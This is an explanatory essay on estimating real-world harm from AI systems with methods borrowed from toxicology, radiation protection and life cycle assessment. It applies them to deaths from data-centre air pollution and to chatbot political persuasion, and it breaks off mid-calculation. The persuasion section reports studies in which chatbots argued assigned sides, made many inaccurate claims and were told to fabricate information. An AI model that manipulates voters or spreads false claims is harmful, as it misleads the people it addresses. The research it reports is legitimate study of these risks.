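# From AI capability evaluations to estimates of harm without dose-response evidence

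## Estimating harm in two stages, and what dose-response evidence adds

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. It may be a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with an answer key), a red-team exercise (testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour) or a trial in which volunteers attempt a task with the system's help. Developers and governments run these tests partly to learn whether a system could hurt people. If a model correctly answers 80 percent of the questions on an exam about dangerous viruses, how many people will come to harm because of that model?

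Nobody can work out from a capability score alone how much harm a model will cause. The harm also depends on how many people will ask the model for this kind of help, whether they have the equipment and patience to act on it, what they could have found in a textbook anyway, and how many victims a single successful attack would have. Two models with identical scores may lead to very different amounts of harm if one runs behind filters on its developer's servers and anyone can download the other. Harm also doesn't have to rise in proportion to the score. An increase from 40 to 80 percent might change nothing if the hard part of the work is manual, or a great deal if the additional correct answers were the last thing a would-be attacker lacked.

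Toxicologists and radiation scientists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A factory can report how many kilograms of each chemical its chimneys release. Specialists then use two stages to estimate how many people those chemicals will make ill. The second stage relies on measured relations between the dose people receive and how often they become ill. No one has measured such a relation for most harms from AI.

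### From emissions to cases

The two stages are clearest in life cycle assessment, a method for adding up a product's environmental effects from the mine to the landfill. Practitioners first compile an inventory of every substance released or used up during the product's life, with quantities. In the second stage, impact assessment, they multiply each quantity by a factor for the damage the substance does. PRé Sustainability's *SimaPro database manual* (2025), which documents a program for such studies, gives the example of climate change, where a kilogram of carbon dioxide counts as 1 and a kilogram of nitrous oxide as 273. If the chosen method has no factor for a substance in the inventory, the program prints a dash. Readers can easily mistake the dash for a zero, and a total that leaves out such substances looks the same as a complete one.

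American regulators of chemicals use a scheme with four steps, which came out of a quarrel. During the 1970s, according to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026), an essay on what AI policy can learn from environmental health, federal agencies drew wildly different risk estimates from the same studies, and both industry and public interest groups took them to court. Congress asked for a way out. The National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, replied in 1983 with a report that regulators call the Red Book. Its central chapter, the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, defines the steps:

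- *Hazard identification* asks whether exposure to an agent can raise the incidence of a disease or other health condition at all.
- *Dose-response assessment* asks how the incidence changes with the dose.
- *Exposure assessment* asks who receives the agent, how much of it, how often and for how long.
- *Risk characterisation* combines the dose-response and exposure results into an estimate of how many people fall ill, with the uncertainties attached. It needs no new science.

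The life cycle scheme and the Red Book divide the same chain at different points. The table matches their stages and gives the nearest counterpart for an AI system.

| Question | Life cycle assessment | Red Book | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it cause harm? | Choice of what to list | Hazard identification | Capability evaluation |
| How much comes out? | Inventory | Part of exposure assessment | Abilities found, volume of outputs |
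| How much reaches people? | Impact assessment | Exposure assessment | Who receives the output, or uses it against whom |
| How much harm per unit received? | Impact assessment | Dose-response assessment | Seldom measured |
| How much harm in total? | Impact score | Risk characterisation | Estimated injuries, losses or deaths |

A capability evaluation fills the top row and contributes to the one below it. Everything further down has to come from somewhere else. Written as a formula, the whole calculation is:

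*added harm = sum over all outputs of (quantity × exposure per unit × effect factor) − baseline*

Quantity comes from the inventory. Exposure per unit is the share of each output that reaches people. The effect factor is the harm assigned to one unit of exposure, and the baseline is the harm people would have suffered without the system.

USEtox, a model for comparing toxic emissions, uses this formula. It was developed under a United Nations programme to reconcile several older models that had given conflicting results. *USEtox human exposure and toxicity factors for comparative assessment of toxic emissions* (Rosenbaum, Huijbregts and colleagues, 2011) expresses exposure per unit as an "intake fraction", the kilograms that people breathe in or swallow for each kilogram emitted. For most chemicals released into city air, the inhaled fraction is around one part in ten thousand. In the countryside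 it is usually at least ten times smaller, because fewer people live downwind. Multiplying the intake fraction by the effect factor gives cases of disease per kilogram emitted. For benzene in city air, the result is 0.00000055, according to *USEtox*, a presentation by Fantke, who directs the team that maintains the model. At that rate, emitting a thousand tonnes of benzene would cause about half a case.

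Effect factors vary so much that an inventory alone can be badly misleading. For ingestion, the 2011 tables of Rosenbaum and colleagues give 0.0015 cases of disease per kilogram of the solvent toluene and 49,000 per kilogram of the dioxin TCDD, about thirty million times as many. Ranking the two by weight alone would make toluene look like the greater concern in almost every real inventory. A list of AI capabilities without effect factors has the same defect, and there is no reason to expect the most impressive capabilities to be the most harmful.

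The baseline needs more attention for AI than for chemicals. Toxicologists mostly deal with it inside the effect factor, by counting only the tumours in dosed animals that exceed the number in undosed ones. An AI system's outputs often replace something people already had, so evaluators measure uplift, the improvement in what people achieve with an AI system over what they achieve with other tools, usually the internet. If 10 novices in 100 manage a laboratory task with a search engine and 14 manage it with a chatbot, the uplift is 4 percentage points, and only that difference goes into the calculation. The baseline also changes over time. Once an equally able model is free to download, a new one may add almost no harm, even while the total harm from such models rises. The result can also be negative, if the system helps defenders more than attackers.

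### When nobody has measured the curve

A dose-response relation shows how the share of people harmed changes with the dose. In a few cases researchers can estimate it from human data, such as the records of workers who handled a chemical for years. For most chemicals they have only tests on rats and mice, which are designed for hazard identification, in this case finding out whether a substance causes cancer. As the National Academies described the practice of the time, one group of animals gets the highest dose it can tolerate, another gets half of that, and a control group gets none. Researchers therefore have results at only two doses above zero from which to estimate the effects of the far smaller doses that people get from food or air.

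Larger experiments help only to a limited extent. The largest on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1 percent, while regulators often care about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Researchers have to choose the shape of the curve below the tested doses, and their choice can greatly affect the estimated risk. The National Academies illustrated this with data from an experiment on mice that received benzopyrene, a carcinogen found in soot. Five different curves fitted the results about equally well but diverged at low doses. Another set of calculations estimated the concentration of a carcinogenic nitrosamine that would give cancer to one rat in a million. Two models gave 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion, and a third gave 2.7, ninety times the lowest figure.

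Most specialists would discard any curve on which each unit of dose does more damage as the dose shrinks, because it is hard to imagine a biological mechanism for it. Thresholds, doses below which nothing happens, are plausible but hard to confirm. The 24,000-animal study at first appeared to show one for bladder cancer, but when analysts replotted the same data on a finer scale, tumours rose with dose from the lowest doses upward. Even if every individual has a threshold, the population may not have one, because thresholds differ from person to person.

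To continue an assessment when evidence is missing, regulators use a default assumption, a rule adopted in advance for such cases. The Red Book lists 13 points in dose-response assessment alone at which an analyst must choose among "inference options", such as how to convert a mouse dose to a human dose, or whether to use the most sensitive strain of animal or pool all strains. It acknowledges that these choices mix science with a judgement about how cautious to be, and that a scientist may not notice which of the two they are relying on.

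One default is the linear no-threshold rule, which analysts apply mainly to cancer. They draw a straight line from the observed data to zero, so half the dose carries half the risk and every dose carries some risk. Another default, the threshold rule, treats doses below some limit as harmless.

A third approach looks for a dose that is probably safe instead of estimating the curve. University of Texas at Austin's *Toxicity Assessment*, a set of teaching notes, calls this a reference dose, a daily intake over a lifetime that is unlikely to cause significant harm, even to sensitive groups. Toxicologists take the highest dose at which test animals showed no ill effect and divide it by safety factors, typically ten for the step from animals to people and ten more for differences among people. With both factors, an animal dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day becomes 0.5. Someone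 who takes in 0.6 exceeds the reference dose, but the method doesn't estimate how many cases to expect per thousand such people, so a reference dose cannot serve as an effect factor. Chiu (2020) adds that a "no effect" dose leaves the size of the effect unspecified and its uncertainty unquantified, and that adjusting for average differences between species adds more unquantified uncertainty.

Life cycle assessors need a number of cases, and they need it for thousands of substances. Huijbregts, Rombouts and colleagues proposed in 2005 to base it on the ED50, the dose that affects half of a population, and USEtox adopted a simplified form of the idea. It draws a straight line from zero through that point, which makes the effect factor

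*effect factor = 0.5 / ED50*

where the ED50 is in kilograms per person over a lifetime. The inputs are thin. For cancer, Rosenbaum and colleagues had usable human data on nine chemicals and derived the figures for 594 others from animals. A further 417 chemicals had come out negative in every cancer test in the database, and the team entered these as true zeros, to keep them apart from chemicals that no one had tested.

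For diseases other than cancer, there was seldom enough data to fit a curve, so the team took the highest dose without an observed effect and multiplied it by nine to get an ED50. The straight line then implies that one person in eighteen falls ill at the dose where the experimenters saw no effect (0.5 divided by 9 is about 0.056). Both could be true, because a test on a few dozen animals could easily miss an effect of that size. Still, the estimate relies on the factor of nine where it should rely on a measurement.

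The USEtox team has since revised this part of the model. For effects other than cancer, the new method starts from the dose that affects 10 percent of people (the ED10), and the factor becomes 0.1 / ED10. The new factor is higher than the old one when the ED50 is more than five times the ED10, which happens when people differ a lot in sensitivity. The revision also weights cases by severity. Fantke gives 44.1 years of healthy life lost for a case of reproductive or developmental harm and 2.4 for other non-cancer effects, and announced that the new version would be released in early 2026. As of November 2025, PRé Sustainability's software still used version 2.12, from 2019.

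This roughness is acceptable because USEtox is meant to compare products or processes, which is why its results are given in "comparative toxic units". An error that inflates every factor tenfold doesn't change the ranking, but it makes a forecast of deaths ten times too high. People who ask about the harm from an AI system usually want such a forecast.

### One exposure, two death tolls

Radiation is a clearer example because the dose is easy to state and one body sets the usual defaults. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent charity whose recommendations underlie nearly all national rules on radiation protection. It measures dose in sieverts, a unit that accounts for how the biological effects of radiation vary by type. In its current recommendations, the ICRP retains an overall figure of about 5 percent risk of death per sievert, and assumes that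 below about 100 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) the added risk of cancer is proportional to the added dose.

Imagine that a million people receive 1 millisievert each. Under the linear rule:

*1,000,000 people × 0.001 sievert × 0.05 deaths per sievert = 50 deaths*

If we instead assume a threshold of 100 millisieverts, the expected number of deaths is zero, because everyone's dose is far below it. Both calculations use the same inventory and exposure, so the difference between fifty expected deaths and none comes from the default assumption.

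Counting the deaths afterwards would not show whether fifty extra people had died. If one in five of those million people will die of cancer in any case, chance alone would shift the total of 200,000 deaths by about 400 in either direction.

The linear rule also requires less information than the threshold rule, because only the total dose matters, and an analyst can calculate that from the average dose and the number of people. If 5,000 people receive 200 millisieverts each, their total dose is 1,000 person-sieverts, the same as for the million people, and the estimate is again 50 deaths. With a threshold, the analyst must also know how the dose is distributed. If only the part of each person's dose above 100 millisieverts counts, the estimate is 25 deaths among the 5,000 people and none among the million.

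The 5 percent figure also depends on judgement. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, who received their doses all at once. The ICRP halves the cancer risk to allow for doses that are low or spread out over time, and describes the factor of 2 as a broad whole-number judgement. A committee of the US National Academies chose 1.5 in 2006, which would make the estimate for solid cancers a third higher.

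*The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) advises against calculating cancer deaths as in the sum above, by adding up trivial individual doses over very many people. The commission, which set the straight-line rule, defends it as a "prudent basis" for protection. A rule that errs towards caution is sensible for deciding how thick a protective wall to build, but it gives a poor best estimate of the number of deaths. Readers of any harm estimate should find out whether its defaults were chosen for protection or for estimation. The ICRP also does not apply the straight line to every harm. For severe mental disability after exposure in the womb, it accepts a threshold of at least 300 milligrays (for X-rays and gamma rays, a milligray is about equal to a millisievert), because the data on bomb survivors support one.

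The choice of default strongly affects the estimate, so people with a stake in the result fight over it. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected formal petitions to drop the linear rule. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reconsider the rule and to adopt "determinate radiation limits" within eighteen months, as one of four orders meant to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* points out that no new health evidence prompted the order, and concludes that whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions. The Red Book's remedy was to keep the estimate of a risk separate from the decision about what to do. The essay also recalls the more hostile view of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who suspected that ever finer calculation would become a standing excuse for delay over harms already plain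 to the people suffering them. Nader had a point about delay, but a regulator who declines to estimate a risk must still decide whether to act, and either choice assumes something about the dose-response curve.

### Where the chemical analogy is weak

Many chemicals, like AI, lack data on the harm they cause. Regulators have inhalation toxicity values for only 200 substances, as Aurisano, Judson and colleagues note, while USEtox offers factors for about 10,000. Toxicologists fill the gap with animal tests, prediction tools and conventions that most of the field accepts, despite some complaints. AI has no equivalent of animal tests and, so far, no agreed conventions. Even with both, it would still differ from chemicals in several other ways.

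A kilogram of benzene is the same everywhere, but nobody knows the equivalent unit for AI output. It could be a message, an hour of conversation, a correct answer or a working piece of malicious code, and two messages of equal length may differ in effect by more than toluene and dioxin do. Text can also be copied for free, so a single generated article can reach ten million readers or none. A chemical's intake fraction, the share of an emission that people take in, cannot sensibly exceed one because what one person inhales is no longer available to another.

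A cancer test in rodents takes about two years, and its result holds for as long as anyone uses the chemical. AI developers, however, replace models every few months, sometimes sooner, and *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* notes that minor tweaks can change how safe a model is. By the time a careful study of one model appears, most of its users may have moved to another. Some findings will carry over, particularly those about how people respond to persuasion or flattery, because those responses change more slowly than software. No one has measured how much carries over. The same essay also notes that limits on a system that produces text, unlike limits on a solvent, raise legal questions about free expression.

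People also choose how much they use a chatbot. An experimenter assigns doses to rats, so a sick rat at a high dose is evidence against the chemical. But if heavy chatbot users are unhappier than light users, the chatbot may have made them unhappy, or unhappy people may have sought it out, and a curve drawn from such data would not separate the two. Epidemiologists have the same problem with diet and smoking, and they have several ways to reduce it. The best is to assign use at random, which works for mild harms over weeks but can't be used to study suicide or a decade of dependence.

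Harm is hardest to estimate for misuse, where a person stands between the output and the victim. Unlike a chemical such as benzene, someone who plans a fraud or an attack picks the target, tries again after a failure and switches to another tool when one refuses, while banks, police and hospitals adjust in response. The exposure term then represents a chain of human decisions, and the estimate has to sum over attackers, their attempts and their rate of success. The slope relating exposure to harm need not be stable. Ten times as many harmful answers could produce no extra victims if they all go to people who would never act on them, while one answer to a capable attacker could produce thousands. For the rarest and worst events, there may be no past cases to base an estimate on.

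When analysts lack a measured slope, they often use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates, with ranges, from people who know the subject. These estimates are judgments rather than measurements, but they are not fixed in advance as a default assumption is. Analysts can ask experts for exactly the missing quantity, such as the chance that a novice who has mastered one step of a task will complete the next. However, experts can all be wrong in the same way, and if an event has never happened, there is no record to check their estimates against.

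## Air pollution from AI data centres

Analysts can estimate the harm from AI data centres' air pollution without asking experts to supply a dose-response slope, because epidemiologists have already measured it. Data centres use electricity, and many of the power plants that supply it burn coal or gas. The exhaust adds fine particles to the air, less than 2.5 micrometres across, which pass through the lungs into the blood. Long-running studies link these particles to higher death rates, and analysts can use the dose-response curve from those studies because the damage doesn't depend on what the electricity was for. The damage also doesn't depend on what an AI system can do, so the inventory for this harm is a list of pollutants, and the estimate doesn't use capability evaluations.

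The best-known estimate comes from *The Unpaid Toll*, a paper that scientists at Caltech and the University of California, Riverside posted in December 2024. The paper projected as many as 1,300 premature deaths a year in the United States by 2030, at a cost of nearly $20 billion, according to Caltech's *Air Pollution and the Public Health Costs of AI*. The latest version, retitled *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), has new figures.

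### From electricity to deaths

US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, about 4.4 percent of the national total. Han and colleagues divide this consumption among 14 grid regions. If data centres used 5 percent of a region's electricity, the team assigns them 5 percent of the pollution from every power plant there.

Han and colleagues then add emissions from the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts. These generators emit 200 to 600 times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as gas plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes*, but they run mainly for testing. In 2023, Virginia's generators emitted about 7 percent of what their permits allowed. The team assumes 10 percent and applies Virginia's emission rate per unit of electricity to the rest of the country.

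The study uses COBRA, a program from the US Environmental Protection Agency, to estimate where the pollution goes. COBRA has a table of how much a ton of pollutant emitted in one place raises concentrations in each county. It covers both particles that come out of the chimney and those that form later from sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which can travel hundreds of miles. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

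COBRA then combines each county's rise in concentration with its population and death rate. Epidemiologists call the curve for this step a concentration-response function, because they measure what is in the air and not the dose in the body. Its usual form is:

*extra deaths = population × yearly death rate × (1 − e^(−β × rise in concentration))*

The concentration is in micrograms per cubic metre, and β sets the slope. COBRA has a low value for β, 0.00639, and a high one, 0.01133. For a million people, of whom 9,000 die in an ordinary year, an increase of 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre gives about 6 extra deaths a year with the low value and about 10 with the high value. For a rise of 10 micrograms per cubic metre, death rates go up by about 7 or 12 percent. COMEAP, which advises the British government, recommends 8 percent for the same rise, with a range of 6 to 9, in its *Statement on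 quantifying mortality associated with long-term exposure to PM2.5*.

Finally, COBRA puts a price on each outcome, including asthma symptoms, heart attacks and hospital stays, but deaths make up most of the cost. Muller (2026) explains in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* that economists derive the price of a death from surveys and from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous jobs.

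Han and colleagues arrive at these totals for the United States:

| Year and scenario | Electricity (terawatt-hours) | Deaths (range) | Health cost in $ billion (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 | 433 (320–546) | 6.7 (5.0–8.3) |
| 2028, low growth | 325 | 705 (529–880) | 11.7 (8.9–14.4) |
| 2028, high growth | 580 | 1,262 (947–1,576) | 20.9 (16.0–25.9) |

Backup generators accounted for 32 of the 433 deaths in 2023. All data centres together caused about 1.3 percent of the health costs from burning fuel in US power plants, factories and buildings that year.

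The ranges reflect COBRA's low and high curves and leave out any error in the emissions or the demand forecast. Deaths per terawatt-hour fall from 2.5 in 2023 to 2.2 in both scenarios for 2028. The projected increase in deaths therefore comes entirely from greater electricity use, and its accuracy depends on the demand forecast.

Muller made a separate estimate for 2025, using records of about 2,800 individual data centres and a different pollution model. Of the $24.6 billion total, $20 billion is climate damage and $4.6 billion is damage from air pollution. Only the air pollution part is comparable to the 2028 figure from Han and colleagues, although the total is closer to it in size. At about $10 million per death, $4.6 billion corresponds to about 460 deaths, or 1.8 per terawatt-hour. Han and colleagues also get 1.8 with COBRA's low curve. This agreement between two air models is reassuring,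 but both estimates could still be wrong if the teams share a mistaken assumption.

### One data centre in Virginia

Vantage's VA2 data centre in Loudoun County, Virginia, runs on its own eight gas turbines while it waits for a grid connection. Cork and Dominici (2026), in *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility*, estimated that the facility would cause 3.4 to 6.5 deaths and $53–99 million in damage a year if it emitted everything its permit allows. They put the increase in fine particles at 0.137 micrograms per cubic metre in the nearby town of Sterling and 0.026 across neighbouring Fairfax County. Fairfax still receives 38 percent of the total exposure because more than 1.1 million people live there.

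The Piedmont Environmental Council, a local campaign group, had commissioned the study, and Virginia DEQ, the state regulator that issued the permit, soon criticized it. In its *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026), DEQ calculated that VA2 emitted 69 percent of its permitted fine particles and 47 percent of its permitted nitrogen oxides in 2025. Those figures would lower the study's estimate by roughly a third to a half.

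Virginia DEQ also claimed that the estimate was at least ten times too high. It attributed most of that factor to InMAP, the air model behind the study's exposure maps. In a single-location comparison for a different plant, InMAP had given a concentration at least five times that of DEQ's preferred model. But Cork and Dominici took their death estimate from COBRA, which has its own air model. DEQ had anticipated this objection and argued that COBRA's model is even cruder. That may be true, but a crude model can underestimate as well as overestimate.

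The exposure maps allow a rough check. If Fairfax's 1.1 million people, at 0.026 micrograms each, account for 38 percent of the exposure, the total is about 80,000 (people multiplied by micrograms). Cork and Dominici's rule of thumb is 0.7 extra deaths per 100,000 people for each 0.1 micrograms, which gives five or six deaths. InMAP and COBRA therefore roughly agree about this site. Both could still be too high. The rule of thumb also uses the national death rate, while Loudoun is one of the healthiest counties in the country.

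The Piedmont Environmental Council (2026) replied that Virginia DEQ had checked whether the site complied with the rules, while the study was about health. The two sides hardly disagree on this, since Virginia DEQ says it has no expertise in health calculations.

Cork has also studied the 41 gas turbines that xAI proposed for its Colossus 2 data centre, near Memphis. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which commissioned the study, says the draft permit would allow nearly 20 tons of fine particles a year. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health interview *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*, Cork put the damage at tens of millions of dollars a year. Cork added that it can be surprisingly hard to find out how much a plant pollutes, because there is often no full record of how often it runs.

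### What developers disclose

Developers publish little of the data needed for the inventory, which should be the easy stage. Han and colleagues found one large technology company that reports its electricity use for each site. For another, they had only a North American total, which they divided evenly among its known locations.

For individual models, the most detailed disclosures report hours of computing. Meta reported that training its Llama 3.1 models took 39.3 million hours on chips rated at 700 watts. Han and colleagues multiply the two figures and add 8 percent for cooling and other overheads, which gives about 30 gigawatt-hours. At the national average number of deaths per unit of grid electricity, this causes about 0.07 deaths, or one for every 15 such runs. The harm varies widely by location, and Han and colleagues estimate that the same run would cause $0.23 million of health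 damage in Prineville, Oregon, and $2.5 million in Altoona, Iowa.

Figures per query are scarcer. *From Cradle to Cloud* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) reviewed 61 works on AI's environmental effects and found only a few industry reports that measure a live service in full, including idle machines, cooling and water. Energy use per query would be enough for a rough estimate of deaths. If a query used one watt-hour, then at 2.5 deaths per terawatt-hour, 400 billion queries would cause one death.

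Lambert and Luccioni found that researchers had concentrated on a few stages. Of the 61 works, 36 covered running finished models and 31 covered training, but only 5 covered preparing training data. None treated the adjustments that developers make after the main training run as a separate stage. Only 8 covered the experiments that precede that run, which can use as much computing as the run itself. Among the reported measures, Lambert and Luccioni counted 36 entries for energy, 27 for greenhouse gases, 10 for water and 7 for assessments of several impacts at once. Data on materials are also sparse.

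Most of the carbon figures are estimates from coarse proxies. Researchers typically multiply hours of computing by the chip's maximum rated power and the average emissions of a power grid. Some use the average for the whole United States to avoid revealing where the data centre is. Estimating health damage requires that location, as the gap between Oregon and Iowa shows. Carbon is also a poor proxy for health damage. Han and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.34 between carbon and health damage across the 14 grid regions.

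In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) took apart an Nvidia A100, for years the standard chip for training AI. They measured the metals in its parts and assessed 16 kinds of environmental damage. They then scaled the results up to the training of GPT-4, relying on unofficial estimates of the computing time. Electricity use accounted for 96 percent of the climate effect, but manufacturing accounted for 94 percent of the human toxicity. Much of the toxicity comes from the heatsink, which is almost pure copper.

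For a single card running in France, Falk and colleagues attribute at least 95 percent of the particle pollution to its use, even though France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants. This supports Han and colleagues' decision to leave manufacturing out of their totals, at least for particles. Toxicity is harder to convert into cases of disease, because the effect factors for metals and other toxic substances are much less certain than the curve for fine particles.

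### What moves the total most

The table compares the main ways in which the estimate could change.

| Change | Effect on the estimate | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that current concentrations are below a harmless threshold | Deaths fall to zero | – |
| Train the same model in Iowa instead of Oregon | $0.23 million → $2.5 million | × 11 |
| Count only AI's share of electricity, at 15 percent | 433 → 65 deaths in 2023 | ÷ 7 |
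| Assume high growth instead of low | 705 → 1,262 deaths in 2028 | × 1.8 |
| Use COBRA's high curve instead of its low one | 320 → 546 deaths in 2023 | × 1.7 |
| Count the plants that respond to extra demand | Neither team recalculated its national total | Unknown |

The national totals cover all data centres, most of which do work other than AI. The subtitle of *The Unpaid Toll* originally referred to the health impact of AI, but now refers to data centres. Muller cites an International Energy Agency estimate that AI accounts for roughly 15 percent of data centres' energy use. Cryptocurrency mining alone causes a quarter of the damage in Muller's total. But AI's share is growing. If AI caused all the growth between 2023 and 2028 in the high scenario, it would add about 830 deaths a year.

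Muller's results are more sensitive to the choice of curve than COBRA's. Using a steeper published curve raises the total from $24.6 billion to $30.7 billion. Climate damage doesn't depend on that curve, so the whole increase comes from air pollution damage, which more than doubles, from $4.6 billion to $10.7 billion.

Both studies attribute the grid's average mix of power to data centres, including power from nuclear reactors and wind farms. But reactors and wind farms usually produce as much as they can anyway, so when a new data centre starts up, the plants that increase their output mostly burn gas or coal. In a region that gets half its power from reactors and half from gas, the average method attributes half a unit of gas power to a new data centre for each unit it uses, although gas plants have to generate the entire extra unit.

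Elsewhere in their paper, Han and colleagues do use data on the plants that respond. For one company's 13 sites, they estimate a health cost equal to 52 percent of the electricity bill, compared with 41 percent for grid power in their national estimate. The two estimates use different sites, software and lists of illnesses, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the correction would be modest.

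Over several years, demand also affects which power plants companies build or close. Han and colleagues note that data centres are already delaying the closure of some coal plants. Developers are planning or building more than 90 gigawatts of on-site gas plants, according to EESI's *Data Centers Are Hotbeds of Health Risks*. If they ran non-stop, these plants would generate about 790 terawatt-hours a year, more than all US data centres would use in the high-growth scenario for 2028.

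Generating power from gas on site may be no better for health than using the grid, because the turbines may stand closer to people. VA2's turbines generated at most 0.78 terawatt-hours in 2025, judging by their size and running hours. Scaled to actual emissions, Cork and Dominici's estimate is 2 to 6 deaths per terawatt-hour, compared with 1.8 to 3.1 in the national estimate. If developers built solar farms instead, the added deaths from generation would be close to zero. Refusing a permit would not necessarily prevent the deaths, because the company might build the same data centre in another state.

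COBRA's emissions data may push the estimate upwards because they reflect regulations as of May 2018. Clean Air Task Force's *2024 Toll from Coal Methodology* (2026) shows that coal plants cut their emissions of nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide by more than a third between 2019 and 2024, though COBRA's projections may already include part of that fall.

A threshold would have the largest effect, but it has the least evidence. The US standard for fine particles is 9 micrograms per cubic metre, and monitors in northern Virginia recorded averages of 6.4 to 6.8 in 2024. If particles were harmless below the standard, the estimate for that area would be zero deaths. Virginia DEQ relied on this possibility, quoting the EPA's view in 2024 that the health effects become less certain at low concentrations. However, *Quantitative Characterization of Uncertainty in the Concentration-Response Relationship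 Between Long-term PM2.5 Exposure* (Coffman, Burnett and Sacks, 2020) describes extensive American evidence for a straight-line relationship with no threshold. Cork and Dominici cite studies of more than 60 million Medicare patients that found higher death rates even below the standard, and COMEAP advises against any cut-off.

Analysts also need to know less about this curve than about the one for low doses of radiation. People near VA2 already breathe about 6.5 micrograms per cubic metre, and the plant adds a tenth of a microgram or less for nearly all of them, so only the slope around 6.5 matters, not the shape of the curve near zero. Researchers have data at that concentration, though less than at the higher concentrations where most people in the studies lived.

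In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the harm from fine particles and ozone in its rules, citing uncertainty. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the agency made the change in a rule that weakened pollution limits for gas turbines. The agency said its earlier figures had given a "false sense of precision", an argument that Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes. If the problem was false precision, the EPA could have published wider ranges. Readers can mistake a blank in a cost-benefit table for a zero as easily as they can the dash in a life cycle program.

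## Political persuasion by chatbots

Exposure is harder to estimate for political persuasion by chatbots than for air pollution. Researchers have good measurements of the effect of one dose, a single conversation, but they know little about how many voters have one. To measure this effect, they randomly assign volunteers either to a chatbot that argues for a political position or to a control group, then compare the groups' opinions. Random assignment removes the problem of self-selection, but almost all of the volunteers who talk to the chatbot do so because the researchers pay them.

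### The effect of one conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told each model which side to argue. The average conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These are points on a rating scale, so a 9.4-point average shift doesn't mean that 9.4 percent of people changed sides, and many may have moved only a little.

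The team also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point. Instructions mattered more. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to argue with facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. The team trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change the participant's mind most, and sent only that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which at least matched a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. An evaluation of the small model as released would have missed a third of the 9-point effect.

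Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, but a larger share of their claims tended to be wrong when they made more of them. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate, so a participant would read six or seven false claims under the most persuasive settings instead of one. The false claims don't seem to have caused the added persuasion, because a model that the team told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than before.

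A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the initial shift remained.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran a similar experiment on voters before three national elections and published it in *Nature* in December 2025. For the US part, they randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* On a scale that again ran from 0 to 100, the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, and the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, Czarnek told Science in Poland. These shifts are roughly four times the effect that researchers measured for campaign ads in 2016 and 2020.

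The team also tested about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The average shift there was about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* Part of the effect lasted at least a month. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign, according to Nature Asia.

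Researchers disagree about whether a conversation with a chatbot persuades people more than a written message does. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found shifts of 2.5 to 4 points and no clear advantage for interaction over a single generic message. If Argyle and colleagues are right, campaigns could expose people to AI persuasion much more easily, because they can put a message in front of people who would never agree to a conversation.

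### The cost of a persuaded voter

A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, and most experiments measure only acceptance. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their surveys, with 10,417 participants, a chatbot and a campaign video were about equally persuasive. One question was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Either method raised the share of participants in favor by about 13 percentage points at once and about 5 points a month later.

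For the video, the team took a price of $50 per thousand showings of a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip, a figure from campaign practitioners. Someone waiting for another video to start pays less attention than a paid participant. The team therefore asked 12 academics and practitioners how much of the effect would survive outside a survey. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. The team used the lowest, which reduces the lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05:

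*$0.05 per viewer ÷ 0.0005 persuaded voters per viewer = $100 per persuaded voter*

For the chatbot, the team bought ads on Meta that invited people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message, or $3.63 for each. Running the model cost about 5 cents more. With the full 5-point effect:

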